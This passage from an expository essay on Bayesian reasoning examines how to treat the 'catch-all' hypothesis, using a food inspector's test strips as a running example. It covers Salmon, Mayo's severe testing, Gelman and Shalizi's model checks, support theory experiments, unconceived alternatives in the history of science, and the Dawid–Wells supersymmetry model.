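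Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, doubt that a likelihood for the catch-all would help even if somebody could calculate it. Citing Fitelson and Thomason, they expect that including "none of the above" would usually change the other posteriors a great deal. The inspector's conclusions would then depend mainly on the catch-all, which is the entry she knows least about.

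If she drops the entry, she still needs a way to cope with a list that may be wrong. Defenders of this view have proposed three.

### Comparing the theories one has

Salmon rejects the proposal to avoid the catch-all by directly estimating P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. His example is the bright spot that appears in the middle of a ball bearing's shadow when a bright light shines on the ball. People who know no optics find the spot very improbable, and when Salmon showed it to a class, one student examined the ball for a hole. A low P(E) would strongly support the wave theory of light, which predicts the spot. But nobody can assess the wave theory while knowing nothing about it. Someone who gives it a prior of 0.3 must put P(E) at 0.3 or more, and the rest of P(E) depends on how probable the spot is if the wave theory is false, which requires the catch-all again.

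Salmon's ratio divides one theory's posterior by the other's, which cancels P(E) and leaves only the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, applies this to astronomy in Galileo's time. In Ptolemy's system everything circles a stationary Earth, and in Copernicus's the Earth circles the sun. In Tycho Brahe's system the sun and moon circle a stationary Earth, while the other planets circle the sun. Galileo's telescope showed Venus passing through a full set of phases, but nobody could detect stellar parallax, the yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that a moving Earth should cause.

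| System | Probability of the full phases of Venus | Probability of seeing no parallax |
|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 0 | 1 |
| Copernicus | 1 | Low, unless the stars are extremely far away |
| Tycho | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an astronomer had thought Copernicus's system five times as probable as Tycho's, but gave it only a 1% chance of producing no visible parallax. After the astronomer saw no parallax, the odds would be 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, or 20 to 1 in favour of Tycho's system. Salmon thinks Tycho's system was clearly the best one available until Newton's mechanics.

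Tycho's system was also false, and the ratio could not have shown this. Odds of 20 to 1 would give it a posterior probability of about 94% if the two systems together had 99%, but less than 1% if they together had 1%.

Salmon's ratio also needs priors. A follower of Copernicus could add that the stars are very far away, which makes the missing parallax unsurprising. If each side adds whatever it needs to make the evidence certain, the likelihoods cancel and only the priors of the enlarged theories remain. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that this makes the result depend even more on the priors, and that anyone who calculates them with Bayes' theorem will still need the catch-all's likelihood. The second point seems too strong, since one can carry ratios forward from one piece of evidence to the next, though one needs a ratio to start from.

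Salmon wanted a hypothesis's prior probability to start from the frequency with which similar hypotheses have succeeded. Mayo asks what anyone would gain from learning that 60% of similar hypotheses had succeeded, even if people could agree on which ones were similar. She would rather know how often this particular hypothesis will make correct predictions, which experiments can help establish.

### Testing for one error at a time

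Mayo's case against the catch-all is clearest in her discussion of a problem raised by the physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists usually derive a prediction from several assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian solution in 1979, using a disagreement between the moon's predicted and observed acceleration. The prediction came from Newtonian theory and the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newtonian theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about tides a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. The likelihoods here follow Mayo's account of the calculation.

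| Newtonian theory | Tides too weak to matter | Prior | Likelihood of the observed motion | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.02006. Newtonian theory still has a posterior probability of 0.897, while the probability of the assumption about tides falls from 0.6 to 0.003, so the evidence counts mainly against that assumption.

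This depends on the 0.001 in the third row, which is the probability of the observed motion if Newton was wrong and the tides don't matter. Dorling's scientists set it low because they knew of no plausible rival to Newton that would have led them to expect the motion. But the row also covers rivals that nobody had thought of. If the figure were 1, the probability of Newtonian theory would fall to 0.225 and that of the assumption about tides would rise to 0.75, so the blame would shift from the assumption to the theory. Mayo concludes that the calculation only restates what the scientists already believed.

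In her view, the failed prediction showed at most that nobody had ruled out a mistake about the tides. Somebody would have to investigate the tides separately to show that there was one. She points to the eclipse expeditions of 1919, when one set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how much the sun bends starlight. The astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to favour Einstein, which made opponents more suspicious, but the case against the mirror rested on a detailed analysis of the data. Nobody had to assign a probability to relativity, let alone to every possible alternative, to make that case.

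Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, states the general requirement. Data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it false, or flawed in some specific way, if it were. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of her 1996 book, turns an earlier version into a formula:

severity = P(the data would fit H worse than they actually did | H is false)

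Suppose the inspector dips ten strips from a large batch in sterile water, knowing that a contaminated strip would turn positive. All ten stay negative. If at least half of the batch were contaminated, the probability of this result would be at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The hypothesis that fewer than half are contaminated has therefore passed a test with a severity of at least 0.999. The hypothesis that fewer than a tenth are contaminated has passed with a severity of only about 0.65, because ten negatives would have a probability of about 0.35 if exactly a tenth were contaminated. She needs no priors. She doesn't need the catch-all either, because the only alternative to "fewer than half" is "half or more".

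Few scientific hypotheses have such a clearly defined alternative. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that an experimenter must know all the alternatives in advance to apply the formula. If H is general relativity, "H is false" covers every theory of gravity that nobody has thought of, so the formula again depends on the catch-all. Mayo answers by breaking an inquiry into questions about particular errors, each narrow enough to have a definite alternative. However, passing many such tests supports particular claims of a large theory without showing that the whole theory is true.

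A stubborn critic could still say that the strips have a fault that no check will ever reveal. Mayo (2021) calls this a rigged hypothesis because it agrees by definition with any evidence that seems to favour the original hypothesis. She dismisses it as an unreliable way of reasoning, since anyone who accepted such excuses would go on doubting good strips however many tests they passed.

That answers the critic well, but severe testing could have helped the inspector only after she suspected the strips. Before that, she needed a reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

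### Comparing the data with simulations

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi look for that reason by checking the fitted model against the data. They treat a model as a set of assumptions and compare its consequences with what was observed. They use Bayes' rule to fit models but not to decide whether a model is true. In the social sciences, they say, everyone knows that all the models are false, so an honest prior for the whole list would be zero. Mayo (2016), in *Gelman at the PSA*, describes their approach as a kind of error-statistical Bayesianism.

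Gelman and Shalizi first fit the model and then simulate new data sets of the same size from it. If the real data look unlike the simulated ones in some way that matters, they change the model. They usually make the comparison with graphs, but one can also choose a number t that summarises the data and calculate

P(t of the simulated data is at least t of the real data | real data)

The inspector can use the number of positive strips as t. After five positives, she is almost certain the kitchen is careless, so she simulates visits to a kitchen where each dish has a 20% chance of being infected.

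| Positive strips out of five | Expected number in 10,000 simulated visits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,277 |
| 1 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 512 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 3 |

Only about 3 simulated visits in 10,000 match the real one, a probability of 0.0003. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, says one can read such a figure directly as the chance that new data from the model would be more extreme than the real data. The check gives a sign of trouble that the inspector's posterior of 0.9999997 did not, and she didn't need another hypothesis to carry it out. Gelman and Shalizi think science often works like this. By about 1900, the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies had made it clear that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

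A failed check can also suggest a better model. Gelman and colleagues modelled how income affects voting in the United States. Their model gave each state its own political leaning but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit the data. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

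Passing a check may be very weak evidence for a model. Suppose the inspector starts by treating every infection rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. After five positives, her fitted model gives five more positives a probability of 6/11, or about 0.55. Her data therefore look ordinary under the model, even if the strips are contaminated and she has learned nothing about the kitchen. Gelman and Shalizi accept that passing a check supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong, which is also Mayo's requirement.

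### Does choosing a test bring the alternatives back?

The statistician David Cox raised a difficulty for such checks at the 1959 meeting recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Let f₀(x) be the probability that a model gives to the data x, and suppose one counts large values of t(x) as evidence against it. Cox defined a family of alternatives:

f(x) = f₀(x) × exp(λ × t(x)) / (the sum of the same product over all possible data)

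When λ (lambda) is zero, this is the original model. Larger values make data with a high t more probable. Cox pointed out that the best test of the original model against those alternatives is to reject it when t is large. So someone who picks t and claims to have no alternative in mind runs the same test as someone who started from this family. Cox called the distinction mainly verbal, though he added that the argument works in both directions.

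For example, if t is the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, Cox's formula turns a fair coin into a biased one. If t is the number of times the result changes from one toss to the next, the formula produces a coin that tends to alternate. Ten tosses that alternate perfectly contain five heads, so counting heads would not reveal a problem. But they also contain nine changes, the most possible, and a fair coin has only a 1 in 512 chance of producing that many.

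Barnard objected that people don't reason from such formulas. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli had asked whether the planets' orbits could lie so nearly in one plane by chance. According to Barnard, Bernoulli sensibly wanted to know whether chance was an adequate explanation before constructing an alternative. Pearson replied that Bernoulli must have had a kind of alternative in mind, because he would have used a different test if he had expected the orbits to spread out. Barnard agreed, but said that the alternatives influencing Bernoulli's choice of test were not statements about probabilities.

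Cox was right that every check can detect some kinds of failure but not others. Choosing t still doesn't require a prior for those failures or an average over all unknown theories, so it doesn't bring back the catch-all that Bayes' rule needs. The problem of imagination does return, because the inspector can overlook a useful check as easily as a hypothesis.

She could also misread the result. When she applies Cox's formula to the careless kitchen and counts positive strips, the alternatives are kitchens with other infection rates. The most extreme alternative, in which every dish is infected, predicts exactly the same results as contaminated strips. Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, warns against accepting an alternative merely because it repairs the misfit. If a check shows that a model's errors aren't independent, one can suppose that each error depends on the previous one, but many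 other explanations would fit equally well, so the repaired model still has to pass its own tests.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, argues that it is better to state the alternative openly. He generated 50 data points around a curve, with a few outliers, and fitted a straight line. The curve was visible, but a check comparing the height of the two end points with that of the two middle points gave a probability of 0.116, which most people wouldn't regard as grounds for rejecting the line. He then fitted a larger model that allowed for curvature and outliers. It estimated the curvature at 0.23, with 95% of the posterior between 0.20 and 0.26, which excludes zero. Kruschke adds that an analyst who wants to reject a model can keep trying different measures of misfit until one gives that result.

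Gelman and Shalizi also prefer expanding a model to merely rejecting it, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The remaining dispute is over how the analyst noticed the curve. Kruschke suggests that human vision may itself be a Bayesian process, with priors over a vast store of familiar patterns. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) reply in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* by imagining an artificial intelligence programmed to analyse data. It could fit models and perhaps build larger ones from a stock of parts, but they ask how it would judge whether simulated and real data looked alike without a little person inside to compare them. They think Kruschke may be right that a program could do this using Bayesian methods. If so, the program would still have a fixed store of patterns and could miss any pattern outside it.

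### Deciding after a failed check

The other Bayesian objection is that a failed check doesn't show how far to trust the model in the next decision. If leaving a careless kitchen open is four times as bad as closing a clean one, the inspector should close the restaurant when the probability of carelessness is above 0.2. If closing a clean kitchen is nine times as bad as leaving a careless one open, she should close it only when that probability is above 0.9. The check gives her a reason to distrust 0.9999997 but no other probability to use instead. The 0.0003 is the chance of such extreme data under the model, not the probability that the model is right or that the kitchen is careless. John Earman made a similar complaint about Salmon's ratios, asking how anyone could use them in ordinary Bayesian decision theory.

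Mark Schervish, a Bayesian statistician, would tell the inspector to add any other model she is willing to consider and recalculate. Gelman and Shalizi call such advice "deeply unhelpful", because nobody can list every model that might be correct. But they do recommend building a larger model after a particular failure, which can be enough for a decision. If the inspector adds contaminated strips, which tell her nothing about the kitchen, the probability of carelessness cannot fall below its initial value of one half, whatever prior she gives contamination. If the threshold for closing the restaurant is 0.2, she should close it regardless. At 0.9 the decision depends on the prior, so she would do better to test the strips first.

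Gelman and Shalizi admit they have no general rule for deciding when a misfit is large enough to matter or what to do about it, and say they struggle with this in their applied work. Their best guidance is to look for errors that would undermine the particular conclusion one needs.

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, accept that models need checking but defend more of the Bayesian approach. According to the rejoinder by Gelman and Shalizi, they would keep posterior probabilities for comparing the models on a list, without treating those probabilities as absolute. This position is close to the silent version of open-minded Bayesianism, which Romeijn also helped to develop. They also argue that if a prior is only a convenient device that nobody believes, a mismatch between the data and simulations based on that prior is less informative.

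An inspector who has time to test the strips can manage without the catch-all, because she can respond to a failed check by looking further. If she must decide tonight, she has to judge how much the failure should reduce her confidence. Suppose her threshold for closing the restaurant is 90%, and she leaves it open because she no longer trusts her model. Her two hypotheses alone would make carelessness almost certain, so her choice makes sense only if she gives explanations outside her list a probability of more than 10%.

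## Can anyone estimate the share? Evidence from judgement experiments and the history of science

Suggested probabilities for the catch-all range from almost zero to almost one. Savage thought that "something else" usually had a very small probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn allow a sceptic to give it nearly all the probability, leaving an almost infinitely small remainder for the explicit hypotheses to share. They also allow an almost infinitely small catch-all for someone who is practically certain that the truth is among the explicit hypotheses but wants to be able to recover if it isn't.

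The two extremes partly answer different questions. Savage was thinking of narrow questions, such as the melting point of californium, where a list of temperatures leaves out little. Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all includes every hypothesis that nobody has written down. The inspector's careless kitchen infects exactly 20% of its dishes, so kitchens that infect 19% or 21% already belong to the catch-all. Defined this way, the catch-all should have a share close to one before she tests a single dish, but this gives her no reason to distrust the strips. She needs to know how likely it is that her list omits something that would change her decision.

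She could judge for herself how complete the list is, or look up how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete. Psychologists have tested the first method, and philosophers have argued for decades about the second.

### Cars that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Engineers draw such trees for nuclear reactors, but this one showed why a car might fail to start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and a seventh was labelled "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

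One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The experimenters told everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. A student who noticed the missing branches should have added their share to "all other problems". The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

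| Group that saw a pruned tree | Missing branches | "All other problems" on the full tree | If people forgot the missing branches | Actual answer | If people allowed for them fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

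The "forgot" column shows the full-tree answers with the missing branches deleted and the rest scaled up to total 100%. Bayes' rule renormalises probabilities over a fixed list in the same way. The first group of students came within about one percentage point of that column, so they answered almost as if faulty starters, faulty ignitions and vandals never disabled a car.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account for them, while students with the same tree made almost none. But the mechanics still gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had, even though they dealt with the subject every working day. A second study by the same team replicated the result and found that people who saw a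 pruned tree also thought a car less likely to fail at all.

There are two reasons not to take the size of the error too literally. First, the right-hand column comes from the estimates of other people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked these against a count of real breakdowns. If people inflate whatever they see on a list, 46.8% is too high. Second, the instructions called the remaining branches "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably have assumed that the tree included the most important causes. The inspector wrote her own list, so she can't rely on someone else's judgement in this way.

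### Why unnamed causes get so little

The best-known explanation is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory*. They suggested that people give probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. When someone compares a hypothesis A with an alternative B, the theory puts the judged probability of A at

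s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s stands for support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Splitting a description into its parts usually brings more to mind and so increases its support.

The car experiment shows how large the effect can be. If the full-tree percentages measure support, the battery, fuel and engine branches have a combined support of 53.3. "All other problems" got 14% when listed with only those three, so its support must have been about 8.7, because 8.7 / (8.7 + 53.3) is 0.14. It already had 7.8 on the full tree. The starting, ignition and mischief branches therefore added only about 0.9 when people had to think of them unprompted, compared with 39 when people could see them.

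This suggests that the inspector should split up "something else" before estimating its probability. She could list bad strips, mislabelled samples, one bad batch of eggs and a misread colour chart, and judge each separately. Her total would probably rise, but it might rise too far, since Tversky and Koehler found that the judged probabilities of the parts tend to add up to more than that of the whole. Their theory describes how people judge and doesn't establish which description produces the most accurate figure. Tversky and Koehler also found the effect to be stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies, so people may do even worse when they judge the probability that a single list is incomplete.

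One disputed part of the theory implies that a person's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to one. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the sums were above one in some cases and below one in others. These results don't show that the students were right, but they are a problem for Savage, who wanted people to consult their own beliefs. Someone could sincerely judge a list 95% likely to be complete and, when asked the opposite question, 15% likely to be incomplete.

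Slovic and colleagues could measure the shortfall because they had removed the branches themselves, but engineers who assess a real reactor have no fuller tree to compare theirs with. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study of the chance that a reactor core would melt. Reviewers were later certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much." At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. An engineer who had treated the systems as independent would have had no branch for that fire.

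### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned to the history of science to find out how often scientists' lists have been incomplete. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets out his argument. Scientists often reason by elimination, as a detective does who clears four of the five people in an isolated manor and accuses the fifth. This works only if the murderer is one of the five. Stanford argues that on remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter or the distant past, scientists can't be confident that they have all the suspects:

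1. Past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their successful theories, which later scientists went on to accept.
2. Present scientists are therefore probably failing to think of some too.
3. We therefore shouldn't believe today's theories where the case for them rests on having eliminated the alternatives.

Philosophers call the missing theories unconceived alternatives. An older argument, the pessimistic induction, holds that because many successful theories turned out to be false, today's theories probably are too. Scientific realists, who hold that the best current theories are at least roughly true, answer that today's theories are better because scientists have tested them harder. The philosopher Peter Lipton compared this testing to natural selection. On this comparison, the failure of weak theories is a sign that the survivors are fit.

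Magnus thinks this reply doesn't work against Stanford. Scientists can only choose among theories somebody has imagined, just as natural selection can only act on variants that have arisen. A realist would therefore have to show that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives, not just at testing them. There are far more scientists today than in 1850, but that may not have made the search much broader. Magnus, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, argues that a scientific community makes progress by sharing a framework that its members don't question all at once. If so, ten thousand physicists working within one framework may explore its details thoroughly without looking much further outside it than a hundred would.

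In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom thinks the argument is stronger without the step from past to present. A single new rival can sharply reduce a theory's probability, as contaminated strips did for the careless-kitchen explanation, and history shows that such rivals have appeared. Rowbottom therefore asks realists why they are confident that none would appear now. If they have no good answer, he thinks it is reasonable to reject realism.

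He adds that scientists who lack a hypothesis can also misdescribe their evidence. He imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find what they take to be pictures of ducks all over the temples of an ancient people in Spain and Portugal, and conclude that the duck was sacred. A few years later, somebody digs up the remains of an unknown, extinct animal with long ears, the rabbit, and the pictures might have shown rabbits all along. Scientists can also underestimate the theories they have. Mathematicians struggled for well over a century to solve the equations for the tides, even in seas of idealised shape, so for a long time nobody knew how well Newton's mechanics could account for them. Every theory on a list may therefore seem to be failing only because scientists haven't done the necessary calculations.

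### Is the history of science a sample?

Anyone estimating the share from this history has to decide what to count. Magnus points out that nobody knows how to count the theories physicists considered between 1800 and 1850, because it isn't clear where one theory ends and the next begins. Scientists are easier to count, and Stanford's argument is about them. In principle, one could sample past scientists and record how many had missed a serious alternative to the theory they favoured.

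But scientists' failures to think of a theory aren't independent. If a thousand physicists in 1850 had never thought of relativity, they all missed the same theory for much the same reasons. That is closer to one failure than to a thousand, so counting each physicist separately makes the sample look far larger than it is.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Stanford counts an alternative as serious if some scientific community eventually accepted it, so a physicist in 1785 who hadn't thought of special relativity had missed a serious alternative to Newton's mechanics. Magnus disagrees, because he thinks that whether an alternative is serious depends on what people know at the time. In 1785, everything anyone had measured moved so slowly that the two theories made practically the same predictions. If somebody had proposed special relativity then, Magnus thinks physicists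 could reasonably have dismissed it as a fantasy, much as we dismiss the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

The historical record is also incomplete. Suppose a historian examines 50 theories that were widely accepted in 1900 and finds that 20 have since given way to theories nobody had imagined then. For those 20, the 1900 lists of possible theories were certainly incomplete. The other 30 may have no serious rivals, or nobody may have found the rivals yet. The true share of incomplete lists is therefore at least 40% and could be as high as 100%. If the historian chose the 50 theories because they made good stories, even the 40% minimum is weak evidence about other theories.

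A Good–Turing estimate would need each theory to be like a fresh draw from a single population. Magnus doubts that scientific cases are alike enough for this, because scientists in different fields rely on elimination for different reasons and face different obstacles to finding the alternatives. Even if 90% of the cases studied so far had gone against realism, he thinks it unlikely that they would justify giving the next one a 90% chance of doing the same. He prefers to examine theories one at a time. Astronomers know from eclipses that the sun's gravity bends starlight, and the sun is a typical star, so they can conclude without eliminating any rival theories that other stars bend light too. The case for dark energy may be much more exposed to alternatives that nobody has thought of.

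This history makes it hard to believe that Savage's "very small" applies to fundamental theories, where people have so often been wrong. But it doesn't provide a figure to use instead.

### When a search finds nothing

Some philosophers have tried to argue the share down. Suppose physicists spend decades looking for a rival to some theory and find none. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger hold that this failure is itself evidence for the theory, even though it isn't something the theory predicts. Their no-alternatives argument depends on a quantity that nobody knows, the number k of alternative theories waiting to be found. They make three main assumptions:

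- The theory is more likely to be right if there are fewer alternatives.
- A search is more likely to find nothing if there are fewer alternatives.
- The failed search affects the theory's probability only by changing what we should believe about k.

Write T for the theory being right and F for the failed search. Then

P(T | F) = [sum over k of P(T | k) × P(k | F)]

The failed search makes small values of k more probable, by the second assumption, and T is most probable at those values, by the first. The search therefore increases the sum for anyone who was not already certain of the number of alternatives.

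This shows that the theory's probability rises, but not by how much. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory has no alternatives and an 80% chance that it has several. She gives the theory a probability of 0.9 if it has none and 0.2 if it has several, which makes 0.34 overall. A search for alternatives is bound to fail if there are none. If it had a 50% chance of missing them all when there are several, its failure raises the probability that there are none to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and the probability of the theory to 0.43. If the problem is so hard that this chance was 95%, the theory's probability rises only to 0.35.

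The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how often people searching for an alternative miss one that exists. Stanford's cases are evidence about this, because in each one capable people missed a serious alternative. A realist could answer by pointing to fields where theories without known rivals have kept passing new tests, which would suggest that searches there don't miss much. The argument also starts from the 20%, so the physicist must already have a rough idea of how complete the list is.

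### An unknown explanation for each fact

Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, assign probabilities to unknown explanations in particle physics. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known type of particle has a partner whose spin, a basic quantum property, differs by half a unit. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva, to find such partners, but it has found none. A second hypothesis, grand unification, holds that the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are a single force at extremely high energies.

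The model starts with four possibilities: supersymmetry at energies within reach of experiments, grand unification, both or neither. "Neither" covers every other theory, so the catch-all is part of it. Dawid and Wells then avoid asking what "something else" predicts as a whole. They take the facts one at a time and ask how likely it is that some unknown theory explains each of them. Such an explanation makes its fact certain by definition, so the likelihood that Barnard said nobody had is simply 1, and only a prior is missing. If u is the probability of an unknown explanation for a fact E, then for any hypothesis H

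P(E | H) = (1 − u) × P(E | H, no unknown explanation) + u

When physicists extrapolate the strengths of the three forces to very high energies, the strengths nearly meet. Dawid and Wells put the probability of this at 0.001 if neither hypothesis is right. Including a 2.5% chance, u, that somebody will find an unexpected explanation raises the probability to 0.026, nearly all of it from u. If they had started from one in a billion, the result would still have been 0.025. They conclude that it hardly matters whether a coincidence has a probability of one in 10⁴ or one in 10¹⁶, because u is larger than either.

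The same u applies to two other facts. The first is that the known matter particles fit into the groups that grand unification requires. To test how surprising this is, Dawid and Wells gave the particles random charges and found 62 consistent sets, only two of which fitted. The second is the gap between the energy scales of the weak force and gravity, which differ by a factor of about 10¹⁶. For this gap, the model also allows separately for the possibility that physicists are measuring it on the wrong scale and that it is less surprising than it looks.

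No one has counted unknown explanations, so Dawid and Wells reason from how known theories have fared. They guess that about one in 40 theories that look as promising as supersymmetry did at the start would turn out to work, and they assign the same 2.5% probability to each unknown explanation. They call this the neutral view, and they also consider an optimist about science, who would halve the figure, and a pessimist, who would double it.

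| | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for supersymmetry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Prior for grand unification | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Each unknown explanation | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Doubt about the scale of the gap | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Supersymmetry before the LHC | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Supersymmetry after the LHC | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The collider's results change the pessimist's view very little. The collider found no partner particles, but it also found that the Higgs boson is fairly light, as supersymmetry predicts, and this nearly offsets the missing partners.

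The optimist and the neutral observer give the two theories the same priors, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.69 comes entirely from their views of the unknown. If the neutral observer keeps her priors for the theories but adopts the pessimist's figures for the unknown, her probability for supersymmetry before the collider falls to 0.49. If she also raises the weight of each unknown explanation to 0.2, a probability of about one in six, it falls to 0.18. If she leaves out both the unknown explanations and the doubt about the gap, it is 0.99999.

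The model also treats the unknown explanations as independent of one another. At 2.5% each, the chance that all three exist is about one in 64,000. But supersymmetry and grand unification do well because together they account for all three facts, and a single unknown theory might do the same. If the neutral observer gives such a theory, one that makes all three facts certain, a prior of one in 10,000, her 0.69 falls to 0.51. If she gives it one in 200, the model's prior for supersymmetry and grand unification together, it falls to 0.04.

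Dawid and Wells aim to show how beliefs depend on assumptions, and their model does this very well. They also argue that consistent attitudes and the past record of physics narrow the range of reasonable answers. That seems too hopeful, because it is hard to see how anyone could use that record to choose between one in 10,000 and one in 200.

### Subtracting from a known total

Estimating the share is more promising for a narrow question that comes up repeatedly. Slovic and colleagues mention that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, though engineers typically don't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. Suppose the engineers of a new dam list every cause of failure they can think of, and the probabilities add up to one in 3,000. If their dam is like the others, the list accounts for only a tenth of the risk, and the rest must come from causes they left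 out or underrated. They can work this out without knowing what those causes are, because the one-in-300 rate includes failures from every cause.

The inspector could do the same if her agency investigated each closed restaurant afterwards. If 8 of the last 200 closures had a cause that wasn't on her list, 4% would be a sensible starting share for "something else". A figure for visits on which every strip came out positive would be better still, but the agency may have seen only three of those. A narrower class of cases resembles hers more closely but contains fewer cases to count, so she has to judge how narrow a class to use.

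Physicists who assess supersymmetry have no such total to subtract from, because nobody has records of other universes in which the forces nearly met at high energies and the explanation is known.

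## Does the share grow when every stated hypothesis is wrong?

Based on her agency's records, the inspector might start with 4% on "something else". That figure won't help her much if it stays at 4% whatever the strips show. Lindley's ε stayed fixed in this way, because Bayes' rule can change a hypothesis's share only if the evidence has a probability under that hypothesis.

A modeller can supply that probability with a stand-in distribution, a deliberately vague but definite prediction that represents every explanation not on the list and that nobody has to believe. The earthquake program NET-VISA has one for unexplained arrivals. Once the catch-all has a stand-in, its share is an ordinary posterior probability, and the modeller can work out when it rises.

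### Two stand-ins for the five positives

The inspector's simplest stand-in for "something else" treats each strip as a fair coin, so five positives have a probability of 1/32, or about 0.031. That is about 195 times the probability of 0.00016 they had under her two kitchen hypotheses together. If "something else" started at 1%, its odds rise from 1:99 to about 2:1, a share of 66%.

She could instead assume that strips turn positive at some constant rate and treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. Under this stand-in, the probability that the next strip is positive depends on the earlier results. After k positives in n strips, it is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the five positives have probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6.

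| Stand-in | Probability of five positives | Share, starting from 1% | Share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strip is a fair coin | 1/32 | 66% | 16% |
| Constant but unknown rate | 1/6 | 91% | 51% |
| Every strip turns positive | 1 | 98% | 86% |

The last row shows the contaminated-strips hypothesis for comparison. No likelihood can exceed 1, so the shares in that row are the highest any stand-in could reach.

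Neither vague stand-in refers to strips, but both would have given the inspector a strong reason to stop and look. With either one, the catch-all's share also falls when the evidence is unsurprising. Five negatives had a probability of 0.64 under her two kitchen hypotheses, so they would cut a 1% share to 0.05% with the fair coin and to 0.26% with the unknown rate.

Barnard had asked how probable heads is given "something else". The modeller chose the answer, one half, by using a fair coin as the stand-in, so the resulting 66% is not the probability that some unlisted explanation is true. A colleague with the same 1% and the same five strips, but the other stand-in, would report 91%. Both figures seem better read as measures of how badly the list predicted the evidence compared with a crude guess.

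### A kitchen that infects one dish in ten

Five positives out of five is an extreme result, and almost any stand-in would have given it a higher probability than the two kitchen hypotheses did. Suppose instead that the strips work and the kitchen infects 10% of its dishes. The two explicit hypotheses, which put the rate at 1% and 20%, are then both false, but neither is absurd.

With a true rate of 10%, a predicted rate of q has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, per dish, of

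D(q) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/q) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/(1 − q))

The careless kitchen is 0.037 nats from the truth, the clean kitchen 0.144 and the fair coin 0.368 (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). The fair coin is about 0.33 nats per dish farther from the truth than the careless kitchen, so its odds relative to the careless kitchen fall by about 28% with a typical dish.

The unknown-rate stand-in does better because its predictions move towards 10% as results come in. Both shares start at 1% in the table, which assumes that exactly a tenth of the strips turn positive.

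| Dishes tested | Share with the fair coin | Share with the unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.013 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.056 |
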